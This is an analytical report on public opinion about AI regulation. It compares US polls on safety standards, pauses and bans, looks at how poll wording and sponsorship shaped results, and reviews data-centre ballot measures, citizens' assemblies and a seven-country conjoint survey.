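The figures also give a rough idea of voters' second choices. Standards are a middle course, so anyone who prefers a ban or no regulation to standards presumably also prefers it to the opposite extreme. On that assumption, 21% of voters put the ban first and 8% put no regulation first. Another 42% would fall back on a ban (63 − 21) and only 9% on no regulation (17 − 8). If Congress couldn't agree on standards, most people in the middle would lean towards a ban, at least as this poll described it.

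One person can therefore support a pause in one poll and reject it in another without changing her mind. A voter might rate mandatory standards eight out of ten, a pause six, and the present lack of federal rules three. If a pollster asks only about a pause, she compares it with the present and supports the pause, as about two-thirds of Americans do. If the pollster also offers standards, she chooses those. She would probably also tell Quinnipiac that companies should slow down rather than stop.

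### Wording that helped the winner

These three questions give no objection to mandatory standards, although the institute's report says it paired each option with its strongest objection. Several other questions in the survey do this. Only the standards option mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control, although a ban on more powerful systems might reduce the same dangers. The labels also differed in tone, with voters choosing between "regulatory guardrails" and a "ban".

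The description of the "no regulation" option was the worst of the three because it gave no reason to choose it, such as cheaper products or faster medical research. The option would probably have received more than 8% with a sympathetic description.

The survey's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, had a position on the subject. In an appeal for donations, it describes its mission as turning public concern into effective governance, with much of its work aimed at the risk of losing control of AI. It gives its polls to policymakers as evidence of what voters want. Its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI legislation, according to the institute's website. Its president, Mark Beall, co-wrote a newspaper article calling for "guardrails" on superintelligence, and the survey also used "guardrails" for the winning option. In the institute's *New Polling* (2026),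 Beall cited an earlier survey as a reason to pass AI legislation "now".

None of this makes the ranking wrong. Gallup found a similar majority when it asked about safety rules and slower development, and that question's sponsor had no obvious stake in the answer. The institute's own survey also allows a rough check, because some of its questions include objections to regulation.

| Policy in the June 2026 survey | Objection or rival aim in the question | For | Against, or for the alternative | Not sure |
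|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, instead of no regulation | None | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required government review, instead of voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Focus on safety review, instead of AI opportunity | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Review like that for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68% | 20% | 12% |
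| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Foreign influence, China continuing without restrictions | 55% | 26% | 19% |

Mentioning an objection doesn't seem to matter much by itself. Mandatory safety tests had 71% support with two objections in the question, while required review had 65% with none. The alternative offered probably explains more, since voluntary review is a respectable option, unlike no regulation as the survey described it. But the table can't isolate the effect of an objection, because the policies differ and most of the questions with objections also gave the supporters' case.

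The objections are vague as well: none puts a figure on the delay or the expense.

The institute also chose which results to count. It says support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. The eight exclude international standards, which got 55% support. There is a case for leaving them out because they are a somewhat different policy, but they were also the item with the strongest counterargument.

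### The same ban at 57% and 38%

The survey asked twice about banning new data centres from the respondent's own community, with identical wording for the ban. Only the alternative changed.

The first question set the ban against allowing data centres with no extra regulation of the AI systems inside them, and voters chose the ban by 57% to 21%, with 22% unsure. In the other, companies could build the centres but their AI systems would be subject to guardrails. Voters preferred this to the ban by 47% to 38%, with 15% unsure. When they had to choose between the two kinds of data centre, 73% wanted the one with guardrails and 6% the one without.

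The 19-point fall in support for the ban was similar among Democrats (63% to 44%), Republicans (49% to 29%) and independents (59% to 41%). When a regulated data centre was an option, Democrats split evenly between it and the ban, at 44% each, while Republicans preferred the regulated data centre by 54% to 29%.

A third of the ban's supporters gave it up in return for promised guardrails that would hardly change life next to a data centre. The guardrails could include safety and security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and retraining for workers. They didn't include cheaper electricity, less noise or limits on water use. Some voters may object to data centres partly because they object to unregulated AI. Others may have wanted the retraining, or found the long list reassuring without thinking about how any of it would work.

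The institute concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. That is a fair reading of the 73% to 6% result, but it underplays the 38% who would still refuse a regulated one. In polls that didn't mention rules, Quinnipiac found in September that 72% opposed a data centre in their community, and an earlier Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 49% opposed new ones in their area. A politician could therefore cite a poll showing opposition as low as 38% or as high as 72%.

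### Losing ground to China

Opponents of strict rules most often warn that China will overtake the United States. Voters don't dismiss the warning, but most still choose the rules.

Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A majority preferred stricter rules even if this might let China take the lead in AI. Republicans were less supportive of regulation than Democrats and independents, though more of them favoured it than opposed it. The firm found a similar majority in March 2025, when the trade-off in the question was American companies becoming less competitive globally.

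This is a better test than the Fox News poll of December 2025, in which voters preferred careful development to a race with countries like China by 80% to 20%. As Balara reported the question, voters could choose careful development without giving anything up, and they could easily believe that the United States would win anyway.

The lead for regulation was only ten points in the Napolitan News Service question that mentioned China, compared with 60 in the Fox News poll, so no single margin should be treated as a measure of how much the public would give up for safety. Napolitan asked which error would be worse, and someone can want careful development while fearing that Congress will regulate too much.

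Sponsors can also word a China question so that caution looks like the patriotic choice. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between moving ahead as fast as possible and a "careful, controlled approach" that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Public Citizen reported in a memo that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution, and it presented the result as a rejection of the argument about competition with China. But the wording made foreign adversaries a reason for caution as well as for speed, so anyone worried about China had a good reason to choose the careful approach.

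Many voters may see some regulation as part of competing with China. In the institute's June 2026 survey, 70% supported requiring AI companies to protect their systems against theft by foreign governments, even though critics said it could be costly and slow development. When asked about priorities, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate.

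Few Americans think their country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June and found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. Most people answering a question about "ceding the lead" therefore don't believe, or don't know, that the United States has a lead, and some may be more willing to give it up for that reason.

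Still, Pew found that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while a third considered it somewhat important and 22% not too important or not important at all. Pew didn't ask people to weigh leadership against safety, so these figures show only that choosing safety over leadership would mean giving up something many Americans value.

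### The case against regulation, in its supporters' words

Supporters of fast development would word the questions differently, and Toscano and Stone tested some of those supporters' arguments. They showed voters unattributed quotations in random order. Their institute campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws, so they had no obvious reason to want the industry's arguments to succeed.

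David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the country must do everything it can to help its companies win and must clear away red tape. In the survey, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Sam Altman's prediction of enormous gains from faster scientific progress was slightly more popular, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. People split almost evenly, 32% to 31%, on the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation. Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to exercise moral discernment was the most popular quotation, with 60% agreeing.

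More voters agreed than disagreed with Sacks's statement about cutting red tape to win the AI race, but only about a third agreed, and roughly 44% took neither side. An industry group could accurately cite the first result and its opponents the second, but both would be leaving out the uncommitted voters. That group is much larger than in the polls on safety standards, perhaps because the quotation is long and makes several claims at once. Its size also suggests that the argument about competition could gain support if people hear it more often.

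Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they told each voter about one imaginary candidate for Congress, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made the voter more or less likely to support the candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates among both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting faster permits for power plants to supply data centres hurt candidates among Democrats, while Republicans nationally were about neutral.

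Because voters were assigned to groups at random, differences between the groups come from the candidates' positions rather than from the kind of voter in each group. But people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. The experiment also didn't vary costs, so it can't show how much support liability would lose if chatbots became more expensive. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries that instead varied the features of AI rules.

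### How firm are these views?

Few of the results depend on people who are unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, standards would still beat a ban by about two to one if everyone who answered "not sure" had chosen the ban. The ban would still beat no regulation by more than 25 points if the unsure had all chosen no regulation. But the 15% who were unsure could reverse the result on whether to ban data centres locally or allow them with guardrails.

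Most people call AI a pressing issue when a pollster brings it up. Balara reported that in the Fox News poll of May 2026, 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% thought it very urgent. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that 81% called it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs.

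Few people choose AI when they can pick only one issue. In October, 3% of voters told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the midterms, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a panel that his firm had found AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

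Congressional offices had expected this. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staff, only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who believes those figures has little reason to fear losing votes by ignoring a policy that 78% of voters support.

Still, an issue can matter to voters without being their top concern. Data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in the exit polls, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is consistent with NBC's 3%, because a voter can name only one top issue but any number of major factors. Voters angry about data centres because of electricity prices may also name the cost of living as their top issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth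 Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports research by the firm Blue Rose that ranks AI above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. But the September poll commissioned by Alex Bores's organisation put AI last of 13 issues, so rankings depend on the list and the question.

It is harder to tell whether AI changed many votes in November. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Democrats did well generally, and Reason reported that those who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason attributes this to candidates in both parties having turned against data centres, which left voters little to choose between. This is plausible, since an issue can't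 easily decide a vote when the candidates agree on it, and voters were closely divided when Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better.

Groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). One of them, Leading the Future, a political network supported by technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates in both parties. These results are weak evidence of public views on AI policy, because the candidates also had to answer for their party's record on prices.

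### What the data-centre ballots show

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills reported that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The opponents' only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters overall rejected data-centre development.

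These votes have an advantage over every poll on AI because they had consequences. A town that refuses a data centre may lose construction jobs and tax revenue. The voters accepted that, or at least didn't think avoiding the loss was worth having the data centre. They may not have seen this as a sacrifice, though, since refusing a data centre can look like saving money if it would raise everyone's electricity bill.

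People repeatedly raised local concerns. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Others objected to air pollution and water use. In Texas, where data centres featured in many campaigns, people were partly angry about public money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres would cost close to $3.3 billion, and quotes an organiser who contrasted this help with school closures.

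There are also signs of wider unease about AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people worried that data centres would expand surveillance. When he explained that data centres help run Netflix and satellite navigation, people replied that those services already worked well enough.

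None of the 41 results shows what voters think of frontier AI rules such as strict liability, testing before release or a regulator's powers. People may vote against a data centre because of the noise, or for one because of the construction jobs, whatever they hope or fear from AI. The places that voted were also not typical. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of these communities already had people organised against data centres.

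Several of the measures were called "moratoriums", which gives that word a third meaning in American AI politics. A town's moratorium stops construction only within its boundaries, so the developer can build in another county and train the same model there.

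## What do people conclude after they have deliberated?

Most people polled about AI have a few seconds to react to a policy they may never have considered. A deliberative exercise gives ordinary people balanced information and time to discuss it before asking for their judgement. Americans who have read arguments on both sides still want important AI systems tested and supervised, and a Swiss citizens' assembly asked for a new government office and an independent auditor. But none of the main exercises has asked people whether to pause frontier AI.

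### How the exercises work

Organisers usually write to thousands of random households, then choose participants from the volunteers by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. All participants get the same briefing, with the arguments for and against each proposal. They discuss the proposals in small groups, where a moderator stops the most confident people from taking over, and they question experts who disagree with one another. At the end they vote, fill in a questionnaire or write a report.

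A deliberative poll measures people's opinions before and after they deliberate. The political scientist James Fishkin devised it in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if people had the time and resources to study an issue (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). A control group makes the result more reliable. In some of the online polls that *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed, organisers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or only to answer the questionnaires. News of a hacking incident between the two questionnaires would affect both groups, so a difference between them would more likely come from the deliberation.

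Stanford University has run several deliberative polls on AI. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents.

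A citizens' assembly writes recommendations instead of measuring opinion. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland that met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI and talked to two members of parliament. They had eight groups of issues by the end of the second day and cut them to five on the third. On the last day they drafted proposals and voted on which to keep, while the organisers edited the text on a large screen so everyone could check it.

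Belgium held a similar panel in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU. It had 60 members, drawn from 16,000 invitations (Agence Europe, *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence*, 2024). They met over three weekends and wrote a vision of what is and isn't desirable in AI, rather than a list of recommendations (Missions Publiques, *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). For the much smaller British People's Panel, the Sortition Foundation randomly selected 12 people, who spent a week attending events around the government's AI Safety Summit and then presented their recommendations (Davies, *People's Panel on AI*, 2023).

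Other exercises have no group discussion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives survey respondents a briefing and asks them to rate arguments on both sides before they vote. The format is cheap enough to reach thousands of people, but respondents can't ask questions or hear how a policy would affect other participants. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs online "Global Dialogues", in which people answer questions and vote on one another's answers. The project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round about what people wanted from AI agents.

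| Exercise | Participants | Format | Subject closest to the four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, February 2024 | 3,610 registered voters | Survey with arguments | Tests, audits, a federal agency, an international treaty |
| United States, summer 2025 | 1,202 adults | Survey with arguments | Tests before an AI program goes into use |
| United States, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | Deliberative poll | Legal responsibilities for predictive AI |
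| United States and India, November 2025 | 503 | Deliberative poll | How AI agents should behave |
| Britain, 2023 | 12 | Citizens' panel | Priorities for governing AI |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Citizens' panel | A vision for AI in the EU |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Citizens' assembly | The state's role, and independent audits |

### Support for testing survives the arguments

The most detailed evidence on safety testing is the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It asked 1,202 adults about a rule that any new AI program making important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, must pass tests before it is approved for general use. The government or a government-verified independent tester would run the tests.

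Respondents read five arguments for the rule and five against it, ending with an objection. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each objection. At the end, 79% favoured the rule and 20% opposed it.

Many people found the arguments on both sides convincing. For example, 84% were convinced that caution is better even if it slows some innovation, and 60% were convinced that caution would raise prices and deprive the country of some of AI's benefits, so at least 44% accepted both arguments. The most persuasive objection, which convinced 69%, was that federal bureaucrats could build their own bias into the tests. At least 48% of respondents found it convincing and still favoured the rule, which fits the wider pattern of Americans wanting the government to check AI while doubting that it will do the job well.

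On a scale where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% gave the rule a score above 5, so at least nine percentage points of the 79% who supported it thought it no better than tolerable.

The survey didn't measure people's opinions before they read the arguments, so it can't show how many changed their minds. But the Program for Public Consultation asked about the same policies again in 2026, apparently describing each one without the arguments, which allows a rough comparison. It chose these policies because they had won support from both parties in its earlier surveys with briefings and arguments, according to its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026).

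| Proposal | Support after briefing and arguments | Support in the shorter 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for new AI that makes important decisions | 81% in 2024, 79% in 2025 | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% in 2024 | 74% |
| A new federal AI agency | 74% in 2024 | 80% |
| An international treaty on large-scale AI | 77% in 2024 | 77% |

Support for testing was almost the same in the longer surveys as in the shorter one. If people supported testing only by reflex, reading ten arguments, half of them against it, should have reduced support more. The comparison is imperfect because two years of news separate the first survey from the last, and the 2024 survey sampled registered voters while the later ones sampled all adults. The briefing also presented the proposal favorably, comparing AI tests to the tests for new drugs before respondents read any arguments.

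A loan-scoring program is also easier to test than a frontier model. A lender can check whether the program treats two similar applicants alike, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an agent will break out of a network. People who support testing loan-scoring programs would probably support testing frontier models too, but they haven't had to consider what happens if the tests don't work.

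### Lawsuits as a supplement

No major exercise has asked participants to choose between negligence and strict liability for frontier AI, or to say whether developers should carry insurance. The Maryland survey comes closest. One of its objections was that existing laws are enough because the company that made or used an AI program will be held liable if the program causes harm, and 62% of respondents found this convincing. At least 41% of all respondents accepted it and still wanted tests first, so they seem to have seen liability as an addition to prevention rather than a replacement. The argument also made such claims sound easier to win than they are.

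Stanford's October 2025 poll covered legal responsibilities, based on a Colorado law, for companies that develop or use AI. The poll dealt with predictive systems, such as software that screens tenants, and left out the generative models that frontier companies build. The law, as passed in 2024, also left enforcement to the state's attorney general and gave victims no new right to sue. So even a clear shift of opinion in the poll would be weak evidence of whether people think OpenAI should compensate a hospital.

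After four days of discussion, forty people in the Swiss assembly agreed to propose a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. This resembles strict liability because providers would have to pay however careful they had been. But the money would not necessarily go to the people who lost their jobs, and the assembly wrote nothing about compensation for accidents.

### A government office and a separate auditor

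The Program for Public Consultation found 74% support for a new federal AI agency in 2024 after people heard the arguments, six points lower than in the shorter 2026 survey. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The objections may have put some people off, but Republican support rose from 68% to 79% between the two surveys, while Democratic support rose only from 81% to 85%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in that time, and Republicans may have been happier with an agency that their own president would oversee.

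The Swiss assembly proposed a new federal office to define and carry out a national AI strategy, and an independent audit body to check whether providers and users follow good practice. This is more specific than any of the poll questions. Separating the two roles is sensible, because an office that promotes a national strategy may not want to find fault with it. The participants also wanted experts and citizens to check how well politicians carried out the strategy. But they didn't say whether the audit body could stop a release or fine a company, and those powers would matter most for frontier AI.

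The British panel wanted new institutions too, including a global body to govern AI. The Belgian panel produced nine key messages and concluded that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act, according to Press Club Brussels' *EU Belgian Presidency*. That is a mild criticism of the strictest AI law of the time, but the panel's vision is too general to give legislators much help in deciding what to change.

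In an exit survey that 39 of the 40 Swiss participants completed, they reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. They still asked for more oversight, which counts against the idea that people want rules for AI only because they fear something they don't understand.

### A pause is untested

The Swiss participants chose their own issues, so they could have proposed a pause, but they didn't. Their preamble described AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but they asked for politics to move faster. The absence of a pause proposal is weak evidence of what they thought about pauses. Switzerland has none of the leading frontier developers, so a Swiss pause would have stopped very little, and the expert sessions concentrated on how AI works, data security and the country's dependence on foreign technology.

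South Korea offers a precedent from outside AI. In 2017 the government suspended work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to resume. At the start, 37% wanted to resume, 28% wanted to stop for good and 36% were undecided. After studying the case and discussing it for three days, 57% wanted to resume, 39% wanted to stop and 3% were undecided. The government resumed construction.

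Both sides gained in almost the same proportion. Among participants who took a side, the share who wanted to resume construction was 57.0% in the first survey, 59.3% after the study materials and 59.2% at the end, according to the figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). Deliberation mostly helped undecided people make up their minds, and hardly changed the balance between the two sides. If opinion on an AI pause followed the same pattern, the pause would keep its lead and the "not sure" group would shrink. But opinion on AI may be easier to move, because the Koreans were deciding about two half-built reactors with a known cost, and the arguments for and against nuclear power were decades old.

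In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the world's population and be independent of companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather help catch the stag but will settle for a hare if he thinks the others are about to leave. On this view, the United States and China need assurance rather than coercion, and assurance requires inspections and a witness both sides believe.

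An assembly could plausibly be fairer than evaluators the companies choose, but it couldn't inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and neither government has promised to listen to it. An emergency would also leave little time to convene one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet in advance and set limits on what officials may do. For a pause, it might decide which test results would justify stopping all large training runs and who could lift the order, details that a single poll question leaves out.

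### Who writes the briefing, and who pays?

Participants usually learn about a subject from material that someone else selected. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls dependence on sponsors and organising committees the main weakness of citizens' assemblies. The organisers choose the experts and set the pace, and assemblies tend to answer the question they are given without asking whether it is the right one.

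The Swiss assembly shows how this could matter. An AI research centre organised it, funded it jointly with a foundation, and supplied the professor who introduced the subject. The participants' final proposals included lasting public funding for AI research, with the centre's own university as an example. This could happen without anyone acting improperly, because people who have spent four days at a university may well think highly of its work. The participants rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 on a scale that went up to 11. That suggests the centre presented its material fairly, but it is weaker evidence that the choice of material was balanced, since participants couldn't easily notice an argument that nobody had mentioned.

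The usual safeguard is to let opponents check the text. Experts on both sides reviewed the whole Maryland survey in 2024, and the researchers made changes in response. After critics complained about its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote the questions for a poll on SB 1047, the California bill on liability and testing, with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The ratio had been 2.6 to 1 in the institute's own poll of Californians.

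That is good evidence that loaded wording didn't create the majority for that bill, though one poll can't rule out that other briefings on AI have swayed people. A stronger test would give two random groups different briefings, one written by people who want a pause and the other by people who oppose it, and measure how much the groups' views differ afterwards.

Funding affects which questions participants are asked. Meta has sponsored two forums on generative AI with Stanford, and *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers the first. Participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, which also lists Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal among the companies in Stanford's later forum on agents. The forums dealt with subjects such as transparency and data retention.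 The findings are useful to someone designing a chatbot, but a company has little reason to pay for an exercise on whether it should face strict liability or stop training its next model.

Companies can at least act on what they hear, which governments often fail to do, but public consultation is a weak check on a company that can drop it whenever it likes. Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans, and that a model Anthropic trained on them gave less biased answers in some areas. But a small internal team, with help from some outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its models in January 2026. Landemore also advised a similar programme at OpenAI, and thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach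 could have supported.

### Can forty people speak for everyone else?

Percentages from small groups are imprecise. Even if each group were a perfect random sample, the usual formula would give a margin of error of about ±7 points for the 202 Americans in Stanford's October poll, ±15 for the 40 Swiss and ±28 for the 12 Britons. This matters most for a deliberative poll, which is meant to measure opinion. An assembly's recommendations don't depend on a percentage in the same way, but a different 40 people might have made different recommendations. Organisers could check this by running two assemblies on the same question and comparing their reports.

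The people who take part are also unusual. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses, 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to give up four days. These volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the right. Of the volunteers, 7% placed themselves towards the right-hand end of the political scale, compared with 11% of all respondents who gave their politics. The organisers partly corrected this by giving some volunteers a better chance of being drawn for the final group, where the figure was 8%, or three people. They couldn't correct in the same way for interest in AI or willingness to sit through long meetings, because they have no population figures for those.

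Surveys that present arguments have larger samples but share some of this problem. The Maryland program recruited its 2025 respondents from opt-in panels, and about 8% of the people it invited took part.

Even a representative group stops being typical once it has deliberated, because the rest of the public knows no more than before. Supporters of deliberation regard this as the point. The group's conclusions are an estimate of what the public would think if it were better informed, which a legislator can treat as advice rather than as a vote. The difficulty is that the legislator must later face voters who never saw the briefing.

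Ireland has tested whether the wider public agrees with people who have deliberated. A citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In March 2024, however, voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on the family and care that were based on a later assembly's recommendations. The government had altered the assembly's wording, which may have contributed to the defeat. No country has followed an assembly on AI with a national vote.

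Cost limits how often anyone can repeat these exercises. Organisers have held more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies and juries worldwide, but they remain slow and expensive, according to DemocracyNext's *New Paper*. Some researchers have tried replacing the participants with AI. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used records of real people from the South Korean poll to simulate participants, but the simulations did not reproduce the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

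Recent exercises have tended to address narrow questions or to recruit stakeholders. For *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) asked a jury of Brussels residents whether AI should help to share out electricity during shortages. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day stakeholder assembly in spring 2026, and the resulting report recommended a UK-wide citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Stakeholders already have an interest in the subject, so their conclusions are a poor substitute for those of people drawn by lot.

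## How do preferences differ between countries and groups?

People outside the United States also tend to put safety ahead of innovation, though the preference is much stronger in Britain and Germany than in India or China. Within the United States, groups that feel very differently about AI often want similar rules.

### A choice between rules in seven countries

The widest comparison comes from the experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at two Swedish universities. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, at least 2,000 in each country. The survey firm Dynata recruited the respondents from online panels.

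Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Its rules would be developed by government authorities or technology firms, and would apply nationally or internationally. A computer set these three features at random, and the respondent chose one proposal from each pair. Before each topic, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI, such as higher productivity and lost jobs.

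Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. That slightly understates the preference, because in about three of every seven pairs both proposals had the same aim, and a proposal in such a pair wins half the time on average. In the other four-sevenths, where people could choose between safety and innovation, safety must have won about 61% of the time:

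56.3 ≈ (3/7 × 50) + (4/7 × 61)

The other two gaps were about 3 points each, in favour of government over firms and of international over national rules.

People also chose the first proposal 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered nearly as much as whether it aimed at safety. This can't have created the safety result, because the computer assigned features at random, but it suggests that many people chose quickly. About 39% failed an attention check, and those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so careless answers probably made the gaps look smaller than they are.

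| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Germany | 21 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| United States | 17 points | 3 points | No clear preference |
| South Africa | 14 points | No clear preference | 7 points |
| Brazil | 9 points | Firms ahead by 3 points | 5 points |
| India | 3 points, within chance | No clear preference | 5 points |
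| China | 1 point, within chance | 10 points | National ahead by 4 points |

The Chinese and Indian results on safety are both too small to rule out chance. China's estimate is precise, with a margin of about ±1.4 points, so Chinese respondents do seem to have been close to indifferent. India's is less precise, with a margin of about ±3.2 points, because the sample included few people with little schooling and some of them counted as much as 17 average respondents. That weighting reduces India's 2,060 respondents to an effective sample of about 310. Britain's effective sample is also small, at about 440, but its 22-point gap is still far too large to be explained by chance.

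Of the seven countries, China had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and India had the lowest, at 4.8. Chinese respondents mainly wanted their own government in charge, though some people in an authoritarian state may hesitate to say otherwise in a survey.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers see less reason to share control with other countries. They also suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to self-regulation because their governments are less well equipped to supervise the technology. Both explanations are plausible, but the study covers only seven countries, which differ in many other ways. The Brazilian preference for firms is also slight, and it appears in the questions about the workplace but not in those about policing or war.

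Preferences varied less by topic than by country. Across all seven samples, the safety gap was 12 points for both the workplace and policing, and 14 for warfare. Support for international rules was more than twice as strong for warfare (5 points) as for the other two topics (about 2 points each). That makes sense, since a country can't protect itself from another country's weapons by regulating its own.

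The researchers also estimated how often people would choose each of the eight possible combinations. The most popular was international safety rules made by governments, at about 59%, and the least popular was national rules made by firms to promote innovation, at about 41%. The researchers liken the first to the EU's AI Act and the second to the current American approach. Americans ranked the two in the same order, by 60% to 40%.

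The experiment didn't cover frontier development. Its proposals didn't mention liability, a regulator's powers or a pause, and they listed no downsides. Someone who wants strict rules on facial recognition may have no view on whether OpenAI should train a larger model. The experiment is good evidence that the general preference for safety isn't limited to Americans, but weak evidence of how Germans or Brazilians would vote on any of the four options.

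### What Britons say about regulators, speed and bans

Britons want a regulator with real powers about as much as Americans do. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a late-2025 poll of 1,928 UK adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that argues for stronger AI rules. 89% thought it important to regulate AI independently, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. 85% would let the government or a regulator remove harmful products from public access, and 89% would let it halt their use. The power to halt would apply to tools "found to cause harm", so people could support it without wanting officials to approve every release.

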